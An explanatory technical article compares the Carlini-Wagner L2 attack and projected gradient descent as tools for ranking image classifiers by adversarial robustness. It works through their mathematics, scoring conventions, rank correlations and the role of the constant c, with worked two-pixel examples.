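# Carlini-Wagner and projected gradient descent: how far the two attacks agree in ranking the robustness of neural networks

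## What does it mean to rank neural networks by adversarial robustness?

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack (the CW attack) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are two standard methods for finding small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers use both to measure how robust a network is, and often to determine which of several networks is the most robust. PGD takes less computation, so people comparing many networks usually run PGD and assume that the CW attack would produce the same ranking. The evidence on whether it would comes from image classifiers.

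An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and returns a label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale these numbers to between 0 and 1 and write the network as $F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Z(x))$. The vector $Z(x)$ holds one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, like probabilities. The label is the class with the largest probability, which also has the largest logit. To change the label, an attacker has to make another class's logit exceed that of the correct class.

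An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define "slightly" with a distance measure and a radius $\epsilon$. A changed input $x'$ counts if it lies within distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$ and the network gets it wrong. The radius must be small enough that the right answer stays the same. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack both ways on one network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and needed a median change of 0.75 for the untargeted attack and 1.20 for the targeted one.

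Both PGD and the CW attack assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and every parameter. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which show how a tiny change in each pixel value affects the logits. The assumption is deliberately harsh because a network that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, as Carlini and colleagues point out, while the reverse does not hold.

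Two measures of distance matter here. For a change $\delta = x' - x$ with entries $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max(|\delta_1|, \dots, |\delta_n|).$$

The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A change can be small in one norm and large in the other. The usual radii for CIFAR-10, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues adopt in *RobustBench* for their public leaderboard of robust networks, are 8/255 (about 0.03) in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, from 32 × 32 pixels in three colours. Adding 8/255 to every number just meets the L-infinity limit, but gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Changing a single number by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms, which just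 meets the L2 limit but is about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. Rankings in the two norms therefore measure robustness to different sets of changes, whichever attack produced them.

### Two scores

Write $d^*(x)$ for the length of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify $x$, with $d^*(x) = 0$ if the network is wrong from the start. Researchers turn these distances into a score for the whole network in two ways. Robust accuracy at radius $\epsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly whatever change of that size the attacker makes:

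$$A(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[d^*(x_i) > \epsilon\right].$$

The other score is the mean or median of the minimum distance over the $N$ inputs. If a network is tested on four images whose minimum distances are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1, its robust accuracy at radius 0.5 is 50%, its mean distance is 0.5 and its median distance is 0.45.

Both scores can be computed from the same curve. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) treats robust accuracy as a curve that falls as the radius grows. The mean distance is the area under that curve, and the median is the radius at which the curve drops to one half. Robust accuracy at a fixed radius is a single point on the curve, so two networks whose curves cross swap ranks when the chosen radius moves past the crossing.

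Each attack is usually reported with a different score. PGD searches within a given radius, so its results are reported as robust accuracy, while CW looks for the smallest L2 change, so its results are reported as a distance. Brendel and colleagues follow this custom, reporting accuracy for L-infinity attacks and median distance for L2 attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes how to convert between the two scores. For an attack that returns minimum distances, accuracy comes from counting how many fall below each radius. For a fixed-radius attack, the minimum distance comes from a binary search that shrinks the radius after each success and enlarges it after each failure until it finds the smallest successful radius. Many papers don't convert, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticizes the mix of success rates and median distances for making papers harder to compare.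 If a table sets PGD accuracy in L-infinity beside CW distance in L2, the attack, the norm and the score all differ, and any of them could cause a disagreement between the columns.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Nobody can compute $d^*(x)$ exactly for a network of realistic size. Croce and colleagues note that exact robust accuracy is NP-hard to compute even for single-layer networks. Certification methods can prove that no adversarial example exists within some radius, but that radius is often far too pessimistic. So researchers attack the network to search for adversarial examples.

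If an attack succeeds on an input $x$ with a change of length $d$, then $d^*(x) \le d$. A failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust at $x$, because a better search might have succeeded. Measured distances and measured robust accuracy are therefore upper bounds on the true values, and a weaker attack makes a network look more robust. The error can be large even with good attacks. One network had a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard. When Croce and colleagues reran one of the four with 30 random restarts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%.

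For a ranking, though, a large error need not matter. Suppose network A is truly more robust than network B, with true scores $R_A > R_B$, and an attack overestimates them by $g_A$ and $g_B$. The measured order is still correct as long as

$$g_B - g_A < R_A - R_B.$$

An attack can overestimate the robustness of two networks by as much as thirty points and still rank them correctly, if it overestimates both by about the same amount. It ranks them in the wrong order when it fails much more on the weaker network than on the stronger one, which happens most easily when their true robustness differs only slightly.

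In *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2020) report mild examples of a weak attack preserving a ranking and changing one. They tested several networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one gradient step and which Carlini and colleagues advise against using alone, and with a 100-step PGD attack. MobileNet-V2, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 had robust accuracies of 53.0%, 53.7% and 57.9% under FGSM, and 47.8%, 47.9% and 51.5% under PGD. FGSM overestimated all three by five to six and a half points but ranked them in the same order. The two attacks disagreed on the order of two networks found by automated search. MSRobNet-1000 led RobNet-free by 59.6% to 58.4% under FGSM but trailed it by 52.3% to 52.6% under PGD. The PGD gap is smaller than the variation between training runs of MSRobNet-1000, so it is weak evidence that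 RobNet-free is more robust.

Other reversals are large. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) examined PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up the picture before classification, and adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples. Under the attacks that the defences' inventors used, PixelDefend scored 75% on CIFAR-10 and adversarial training 47%. Under a stronger attack, PixelDefend fell below 10%. The adversarially trained network still scored 44.71% in the best outside evaluation that Brendel and colleagues cite. The original attacks had therefore overstated PixelDefend's robustness by more than 65 points and that of adversarial training by two or three. Uneven errors of this size often come from gradient masking, where the network's gradients don't help an attack find the adversarial examples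 that still exist.

The CW attack can also overestimate robustness. On two networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Brendel and colleagues found median CW distances of 3.24 for an adversarially trained network and 2.78 for one with a provable defence, after trying 96 settings of the attack. Their own attack, which follows the boundary between right and wrong answers, found distances of 1.15 and 1.62. The CW attack had therefore overestimated the first network by at least 2.09 and the second by at least 1.16, enough to rank the wrong network first, judging by the smaller distances. PGD and the CW attack could thus agree on a ranking that is wrong, since both might overestimate the same network.

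### Measuring how far two rankings agree

When two attacks each rank a few dozen networks, Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau can measure how similar the two orders are. Both run from 1 (identical order) to −1 (exactly reversed), with values near 0 when one order does not help predict the other.

For Spearman's rho, replace each score by its rank and let $D_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of network $i$. With $n$ networks and no ties,

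$$\text{rho} = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

Kendall's tau works with pairs. Of the $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs of networks, let $C$ be the number that both attacks put in the same order and $O$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Again without ties,

$$\text{tau} = \frac{C - O}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Here are five invented networks with the mean distance that a fast and a slow attack find for each.

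| Network | Fast attack | Rank | Slow attack | Rank | $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2.1 | 2 | 1.7 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.6 | 3 | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1.2 | 4 | 0.6 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 0.9 | 5 | 0.7 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Of the ten pairs, A–B and D–E change order and the other eight do not, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Because the two measures give different values for the same rankings, one paper's rho can't be compared directly with another paper's tau.

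Tau and rho also weight errors differently. Suppose the slow attack had given A a distance of 1.0 and left D ahead of E. A would then drop from first to third, behind B and C. Two of the ten pairs would again be in opposite order, so tau would stay at 0.6. But rho would fall to 0.7, because it squares the differences in rank and so penalises one long move more than several short ones.

Tau, unlike rho, translates directly into the share of network pairs that the two attacks rank in opposite order. Without ties, that share is $(1 - \text{tau})/2$. A tau of 0.5 therefore means that the attacks disagree on a quarter of all pairs, which for 100 networks is more than 1,200 of the 4,950 pairs. Neither number shows where in the ranking the disagreements occur, which matters a lot to someone who only wants the most robust network.

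Tau and rho are coarse measures when the sample is small. With three networks, for example, tau can take only four values. The table containing the two MNIST networks above also includes a distilled network, which came last under both attacks. The attacks therefore disagree on one of the three pairs, which gives a tau of 0.33 and a rho of 0.5. A correlation of 1 is also not always the right standard, because even a single attack can rank networks differently at different radii. *GREAT Score* (2023) reports a rho of 0.9485 between AutoAttack's rankings of CIFAR-10 networks at radius 0.3 and radius 0.7.

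### Who relies on the agreement

*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 283 ready-made networks, scoring each by its mean L2 distance on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It used PGD because the CW attack is "extremely slow to compute". Even PGD took between 30 and 240 minutes per network, or about 140 to 1,130 hours for the whole set if run one network after another. The main result, that more accurate networks tolerate larger changes, depends on how the networks are ordered, so it would be in doubt if another good attack ordered them differently.

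The other case is architecture search, in which a program tries out thousands of network designs and keeps the best. *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls most attacks too slow for this and instead reuses adversarial examples made on other networks. *A3D* (2022) reports that switching from FGSM to PGD about doubles the computation for one family of searches. Ning and colleagues estimate that a seven-step PGD attack takes almost as much computation as eight ordinary accuracy tests. They argue that a search can use inaccurate scores if the relative order is right, so they used FGSM on half the validation images, which cut the time per design from 25 minutes to 3.

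To justify the shortcut, the researchers compared the two attacks on 200 random designs and found a rho of 0.97. The score they ranked was the average of accuracy under attack and accuracy on unchanged images. Accuracy on unchanged images is the same for both attacks, so rankings based only on accuracy under attack may agree less. The designs also shared the weights of one large network trained against PGD. When the researchers used FGSM for training as well, rho against the PGD-based scores dropped to 0.085. They blame the weak attack used in training, but the weights changed along with the attack in that comparison, so the drop does not measure FGSM's failure alone.

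A public dataset now saves researchers some of this work. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) covers every unique design in NAS-Bench-201, a standard catalogue of small networks, and compares accuracies with Kendall's tau. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) counts 6,466 of these designs and lists the attacks as FGSM, PGD and two components of AutoAttack. CW is not among them, so anyone who picks a design by its PGD score is assuming that it would also rank well under CW.

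## How do the two attacks work?

An attacker has to cause a wrong label while keeping the change to the input small. These aims conflict because larger changes cause errors more easily. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts gradient-based attacks by how they handle this conflict. PGD is a fixed-budget attack, which tries to make the network as wrong as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the change. The CW attack is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a wrong label.

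### Projected gradient descent

PGD needs a number that measures how wrong the network is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. For an input $x$ with correct class $y$ it is

$$L(x, y) = -\log F(x)_y,$$

where $F(x)_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0 when this probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters. PGD leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture. (The name says "descent" because raising a loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

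Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat projected gradient descent as a search for the largest loss among all points within distance $\epsilon$ of the original input.

1. Pick a random starting point $x_0$ in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, $g_k = \nabla_x L(x_k, y)$.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
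4. If the step has left the ball, project back, which means moving to the nearest point in the ball. Then return to the second step, until the planned number of steps is used up.

The third and fourth steps depend on the norm. For L-infinity the update is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\infty\big(x_k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\big),$$

and for L2 it is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_2\left(x_k + \alpha \,\frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|_2}\right).$$

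The L-infinity step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The L2 step moves the whole picture a distance $\alpha$ along the gradient, so pixels with larger gradients change more. The projections $\Pi_\infty$ and $\Pi_2$ act on the total change $\delta = x_k - x$. In the software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), the L-infinity projection cuts off each entry of $\delta$ at $\pm\epsilon$, and the L2 projection multiplies $\delta$ by the smaller of 1 and $\epsilon/\|\delta\|_2$. A further cut-off keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1.

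Both updates use only the gradient's direction or its signs, not its length. A very small gradient therefore moves the image as far as a large one, unless the computer rounds the small gradient to zero.

An older attack, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random start. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* while testing whether adversarial pictures still fool a network after being printed and photographed. They changed each pixel value by one brightness level out of 255 per step. They took $\min(\epsilon + 4,\ 1.25\epsilon)$ steps, which gives 10 steps for a radius of 8 levels and 20 for a radius of 16. They chose this rule of thumb so that the picture could reach the edge of the ball with a manageable amount of computation. The basic iterative method always starts from the original picture, so running it again gives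 the same result. With PGD, a tester can use several random starting points and count a picture as robust only if no run fools the network.

### Is PGD as strong as any gradient-based attack?

Mądry and colleagues used PGD for adversarial training, so they needed to know whether a better attack would defeat the networks they trained. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to all first-order attacks, meaning attacks that use gradients but no higher derivatives. CW is also a first-order attack, so if the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD should resist CW at the same radius and in the same norm.

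Their evidence came from restarting PGD many times. In 20 runs from random points around the same picture, the loss rose quickly and levelled off at similar values. They then ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of a few pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the final losses again clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two of them, so PGD had found many separate peaks of nearly the same height. Mądry and colleagues concede that an isolated, much higher peak could still exist, but they argue that it would be hard to find with gradient methods.

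The experiment supports a narrower claim than the conjecture. It covers only L-infinity balls and the cross-entropy loss, and it compares PGD runs only with other PGD runs. Similar losses also don't guarantee the same label, because the network can classify an image near the decision boundary correctly after one run and misclassify it after another. On the paper's adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy under a 40-step attack was 93.2% with one run and 90.4% with 20 runs. With 100 steps, it fell from 91.8% to 89.3%. These drops are modest, but larger than the gap between many pairs of networks that people want to rank.

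The conjecture looks weaker in L2. Mądry and colleagues report that their MNIST network, trained against L-infinity attacks, stayed fairly accurate against L2 PGD even at a radius of 4.5. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the boundary-following attack of Brendel and colleagues, which also uses gradients, needed a median change of only 1.15 to cause misclassification. First-order attacks can evidently differ a lot in strength, though that alone doesn't make their rankings disagree.

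### Turning PGD into a minimum-distance attack

A single PGD run does not show how far away the nearest adversarial example is. Because PGD raises the loss as far as it can, it usually ends on the surface of the ball, as *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) points out. The length of the change it returns therefore mostly reflects the radius the tester chose.

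A binary search over the radius solves this. Each run tests the midpoint between a radius at which the attack fails and one at which it succeeds. This halves the interval, so ten runs shrink it about a thousandfold. Linsley and colleagues obtained their distances this way, using a three-step L2 PGD attack and radii between 0.001 and 10.

The method works on a simple classifier whose true minimum distance is known. Take a picture with two pixels, $x = (0.8, 0.9)$, and two classes. Let the logit of the correct class exceed that of the other class by

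$$m(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 4.$$

For the original picture, this margin is 2.4 + 3.6 − 4 = 2, and the label changes when it falls below 0. The weights (3, 4) have length $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so the margin can fall by at most 5 for each unit of L2 distance. The boundary is therefore at an L2 distance of 2/5 = 0.4.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss points in the direction (−0.6, −0.8) everywhere. Start at the original for simplicity, with a radius of 0.3 and steps of 0.1. After three steps the change is (−0.18, −0.24), and the margin is 2 − 0.54 − 0.96 = 0.5. A fourth step would leave the ball, so the projection cancels it and PGD fails. With a radius of 0.5, five steps give a change of (−0.3, −0.4) and a margin of −0.5, so PGD succeeds. A binary search that starts with the interval from 0 to 0.5 then runs like this:

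| Radius tried | Margin after PGD | Result | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | fails | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.125 | fails | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | −0.1875 | succeeds | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 0.40625 | −0.03125 | succeeds | 0.375 to 0.40625 |

Further runs close in on 0.4.

On the same classifier, L-infinity PGD succeeds at a radius of 0.3, where L2 PGD failed. It changes both pixels by −0.3, which brings the margin to 2 − 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.1. This change has an L2 length of about 0.42, so it falls outside the L2 ball of radius 0.3. The L-infinity boundary lies at 2/(3 + 4), or about 0.29. A second classifier with weights (0, 5.5) and the same margin of 2 has its boundary at 2/5.5, or about 0.36, in both norms. The first classifier is therefore more robust in L2 (0.4 against 0.36) and the second in L-infinity (0.36 against 0.29). The ranking reverses even though PGD finds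 the exact answer in both norms.

On real networks the binary search is less dependable. An adversarial example within one radius is also within every larger radius, but PGD may fail to find it. If PGD misses an example that exists at the radius being tested, the binary search discards all smaller radii and returns too large a distance. More steps and restarts make this less likely, but each radius then takes longer to test.

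Carlini and Wagner also searched for the smallest radius at which the earlier basic iterative method succeeded, and compared it with the change needed by a separate L-infinity attack of their own. With random target classes, the iterative method needed an average change of 0.19 on MNIST and 0.014 on CIFAR-10, while their attack needed 0.16 and 0.013. With the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, the iterative method did slightly better, at 0.0078 against 0.0092. So on ordinary networks, at least in L-infinity, a fixed-radius attack with a search over the radius can come close to one designed to minimise distance.

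### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The CW attack starts from the minimum distance itself. For an original picture $x$ and a target class $t$, it seeks the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that } C(x + \delta) = t \ \text{ and } \ x + \delta \in [0, 1]^n,$$

where $C$ is the label that the network returns. Gradient methods can't handle the first condition directly, because a label is either right or wrong and gives no hint of how close it is to changing. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a function $f$ that is positive while the attack is failing and reaches 0 when the network returns the target class. They then add this function to the squared distance, with a weight $c$:

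$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta) \quad \text{such that } x + \delta \in [0, 1]^n.$$

The constant $c$ sets how much extra distance the attack allows in exchange for progress towards the wrong label. CW penalizes larger changes but sets no maximum radius, which is why *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls it a soft-constraint attack.

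#### Choosing the function f

Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for $f$, some using the probabilities $F$ and others the logits $Z$. In the table below, $F_{\text{rival}}$ and $Z_{\text{rival}}$ are the largest probability and logit among the classes other than the target, $(a)^+$ is the larger of $a$ and 0, and softplus is a smooth version of $(a)^+$. The results are for 1,000 MNIST attacks with random target classes. The mean distance includes only successful attacks.

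| Candidate | Form | Mean L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | cross-entropy, shifted by a constant | 4.35 | 100% |
| $f_2$ | $(F_{\text{rival}} - F_t)^+$ | 3.22 | 44% |
| $f_3$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(F_{\text{rival}} - F_t) - \log 2$ | 3.47 | 44% |
| $f_4$ | $(0.5 - F_t)^+$ | 4.03 | 55% |
| $f_5$ | a logarithm of $F_t$ | 3.58 | 100% |
| $f_6$ | $(Z_{\text{rival}} - Z_t)^+$ | 3.47 | 100% |
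| $f_7$ | $\mathrm{softplus}(Z_{\text{rival}} - Z_t) - \log 2$ | 3.53 | 100% |

(The paper prints $f_5$ as $-\log(2F_t - 2)$, which cannot be right, because $2F_t - 2$ is never positive. Carlini and Wagner may have meant $-\log(2F_t)$, which reaches 0 when the target's probability is one half.)

The low distance for $f_2$ is misleading because that candidate failed in more than half of the attacks and probably succeeded on the easier ones. Among the four candidates that always succeeded, the logit difference $f_6$ found the smallest changes. Cross-entropy, the most common choice in earlier work, needed changes about 25% larger.

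Carlini and Wagner explain the result by following the straight line from an original picture to an adversarial example. Along this line the target's logit rises almost steadily, but its probability stays near 0 for most of the way and then rises sharply. A function built on the probability is therefore almost flat at the start and steep near the boundary. For $f_1$ they measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the original and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, which is about 500,000 times larger. No single value of $c$ suits both places. If $c$ is large enough to change the picture at the start, $f$ later overwhelms the distance term, and the search moves towards the wrong label without keeping the change small. The logit difference has a similar slope all the way, so one value of $c$ can keep the two terms in balance.

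CW adds two quantities, and their relative sizes determine where the search goes. PGD needs less balancing because it uses a single loss. It also ignores the gradient's length, so a small gradient at the start does not slow it down.

#### The confidence parameter

The final attack uses $f_6$ with one addition, the confidence parameter $\kappa$ (kappa):

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

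With $\kappa = 0$, the function stops falling once the target's logit equals the largest other logit, so changing the picture further doesn't help the attack. The function keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 higher than the others if $\kappa = 5$. Carlini and Wagner used larger values to make adversarial examples that also fool other networks, but set $\kappa$ to 0 when they measured distances. The setting matters for a ranking because a positive $\kappa$ pushes the picture past the boundary, which makes the change larger. In the two-pixel example, $\kappa = 1$ would raise the distance from 0.4 to (2 + 1)/5 = 0.6.

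This version is targeted, so Carlini and Wagner approximate the smallest change that produces any wrong label by attacking every wrong class and keeping the easiest. On their CIFAR-10 network, the mean distance was 0.17 for the easiest class, 0.33 for a random class and 0.51 for the hardest. Two CW scores are therefore comparable only if the testers chose targets in the same way. Nicolae and colleagues also give an untargeted form, which subtracts the largest wrong-class logit from the correct class's logit and needs only one attack per picture.

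#### Keeping the pixels in range

The remaining condition is that every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. The CW attack meets it by a change of variables. It gives each pixel a new variable $w_i$, which can be any real number, and sets

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big).$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1. For example, $w_i$ values of −2, 0 and 2 give pixel values of about 0.02, exactly 0.5 and about 0.98. The search can therefore give $w$ any value without producing an invalid picture.

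Carlini and Wagner compared the change of variables with two simpler methods. One clips the pixel values to the valid range after every step, which can disrupt optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps. The other clips them inside the function being minimised, where a pixel can get stuck because its gradient is zero once its value is far outside the range. With $f_6$ and random targets on MNIST, the mean distances were 3.47 for the change of variables, 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside the function. The tanh is therefore useful more for convenience than for making the attack stronger. Carlini and Wagner call the first simpler method "projected gradient descent", but it projects only onto the range of valid pixel values and has no radius $\epsilon$.

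#### The full attack

Putting the pieces together, the CW attack searches for the $w$ that minimises

$$\left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1) - x\right\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)\right).$$

It does so with Adam, an optimiser that uses past gradients to adapt the step for each variable. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which found equally good adversarial examples but needed far more steps. An outer search repeats the process with different values of $c$.

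With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ pulls the picture towards the boundary while the network still returns another class, and the distance term pulls it back towards the original. Once the picture crosses the boundary, $f$ is flat, so only the distance term acts and the picture moves back. It ends up hovering around the boundary, and the attack keeps the successful version closest to the original.

In the two-pixel example, ignore the tanh and consider changes of length $s$ in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). The margin is then $2 - 5s$, so the attack minimises

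$$s^2 + c \cdot \max(2 - 5s,\ 0).$$

With $c = 1$, the sum falls until $s = 0.4$ and then rises, so CW finds the same distance as PGD with a binary search. With any $c$ below 0.16, CW would stop short of the boundary. L2 PGD and CW agree on every linear classifier if both run to completion. When they disagree on a real network, the difference must come from the curvature of its boundary or from how well each search handles that curvature.

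Rounding and differences in software can both affect a CW score. Digital pictures store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, and CW changes are often so small that rounding to these levels undoes them. Carlini and Wagner round the result and, where necessary, adjust single pixel values until the attack works again. The code that Carlini (2016) published requires a network without its softmax layer, because the attack uses the logits. Nicolae and colleagues replaced Adam with gradient descent that searches for a good step size at each step. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results. Two papers that report CW distances may therefore have run somewhat different searches.

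### Margin-loss PGD, the other "CW"

Many papers use the label "CW" for something else. They run PGD as described above but replace the cross-entropy loss with the logit difference from Carlini and Wagner:

$$L_{\text{margin}}(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_y.$$

This is margin-loss PGD, with a fixed radius, a projection and fixed-size steps. It has no distance term or constant $c$, and it doesn't use Adam. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use the clearer name PGDCW in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*. The label "CW" goes back at least to Mądry and colleagues, who use it in their tables for PGD with this loss and use "CW+" for the same attack with $\kappa = 50$.

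The two losses can send PGD in different directions. Xu and colleagues write out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which in the notation used here is

$$\nabla L = (F_y - 1)\,\nabla Z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} F_i\,\nabla Z_i.$$

Cross-entropy pushes up the logits of all the wrong classes, each in proportion to its probability, while the margin loss pushes up only the highest wrong-class logit. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the gradients of both losses point in the same direction and PGD takes the same steps with either.

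The choice of loss made little difference in the tests by Mądry and colleagues. Their MNIST network had an accuracy of 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 94.0% under 40 steps of PGD with the margin loss. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD and 46.8% under 30 steps with the margin loss. Neither table includes the CW attack, so these figures are evidence only that two versions of PGD agree on two networks.

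A result labelled "CW" but reported with a radius or a step count usually comes from PGD run on the Carlini-Wagner margin loss, not from the original CW attack. For example, if a table has columns headed PGD-20 and CW-20 and both report accuracy at 8/255 in L-infinity, the CW-20 column is margin-loss PGD. The two columns share the norm, the radius and the search method, so they should rank networks more similarly than PGD and the original CW attack would.

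| | PGD | Margin-loss PGD | CW attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | radius $\epsilon$ | radius $\epsilon$ | constant $c$ within each run, no radius |
| What is minimised | the negative of the loss, inside the ball | the negative of the loss, inside the ball | squared L2 distance plus $c$ times the loss |
| Loss | cross-entropy | logit difference | logit difference, cut off at $-\kappa$ |
| Optimiser | fixed-size gradient steps with projection | fixed-size gradient steps with projection | Adam, on the tanh variables |
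| Output | a changed picture within the radius, which may or may not fool the network | a changed picture within the radius, which may or may not fool the network | the closest adversarial example found |
| Usual score | robust accuracy | robust accuracy | mean or median L2 distance |

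## What does the constant c do, and how many gradient steps does Carlini-Wagner need?

The two-pixel classifier with weights (3, 4) and a margin of 2 shows why the CW attack needs a large enough constant $c$. Until a change of length $s$ reaches the boundary, the attack minimises

$$s^2 + c\,(2 - 5s).$$

The derivative, $2s - 5c$, is zero at $s = 2.5c$. With $c = 0.1$, the attack stops at a length of $s = 0.25$, where the margin is still 0.75, and finds no adversarial example. The attack reaches the boundary, at $s = 0.4$, when $c = 0.4/2.5 = 0.16$. Larger values of $c$ also give $s = 0.4$.

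Multiplying all the logits by ten changes neither the pictures' labels nor the boundary, so the new classifier is exactly as robust as the old one. But the margin is now $20 - 50s$, the attack moves the picture by $25c$, and the threshold for $c$ falls to 0.016. With $c = 0.1$, the attack fails on the original classifier and succeeds on the scaled one.

The same calculation works for any linear classifier. If the margin falls by $G$ for each unit of distance and the boundary is at distance $d$, the smallest $c$ that works is

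$$c_{\min} = \frac{2d}{G}.$$

The attack needs a larger $c$ when the boundary is farther away and a smaller $c$ when the logits are steeper, so using a fixed $c$ can reverse a ranking. A classifier with the original weights and a margin of 1.5 has its boundary at a distance of 0.3, and the attack needs $c = 0.12$ to reach it. With $c = 0.1$, the attack fails on this classifier but succeeds at a distance of 0.4 on the scaled one, so the less robust classifier looks more robust.

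Differences in scale this large occur in real networks. Defensive distillation, an early defence, divides the logits by a constant during training but not afterwards. With a constant of 100, the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. Yet on the distilled MNIST network, the attack needed a mean change of 1.7 to reach the easiest target class, only 25% more than the 1.36 it needed on the ordinary network.

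### Searching for c

Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on an MNIST network with values of $c$ from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1 and always succeeded when it was above 1, but above 1 the changes to the images grew larger.

The two-pixel example doesn't show this second effect, because its boundary is straight and the direction that reduces the margin fastest is also the shortest way across. On a curved boundary the two directions can differ. When $c$ is large, the distance term has almost no influence at first, so the attack moves the picture in the direction that reduces the margin fastest, and the picture may cross the boundary far from the nearest point. A smaller $c$ makes the attack reduce the distance and the margin together.

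Carlini and Wagner therefore use the smallest $c$ that produces an adversarial example. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance from the best $c$ they could find, and in 98% it was within 30%. So even a perfect search for the smallest $c$ leaves some error in the distance.

The best $c$ also varies a lot between pictures. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, plotted it for MNIST pictures and found values from $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to $2^5$ (32). Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values than ordinary ones. The formula for linear classifiers predicts this if adversarially trained networks have boundaries further away or less steep logits.

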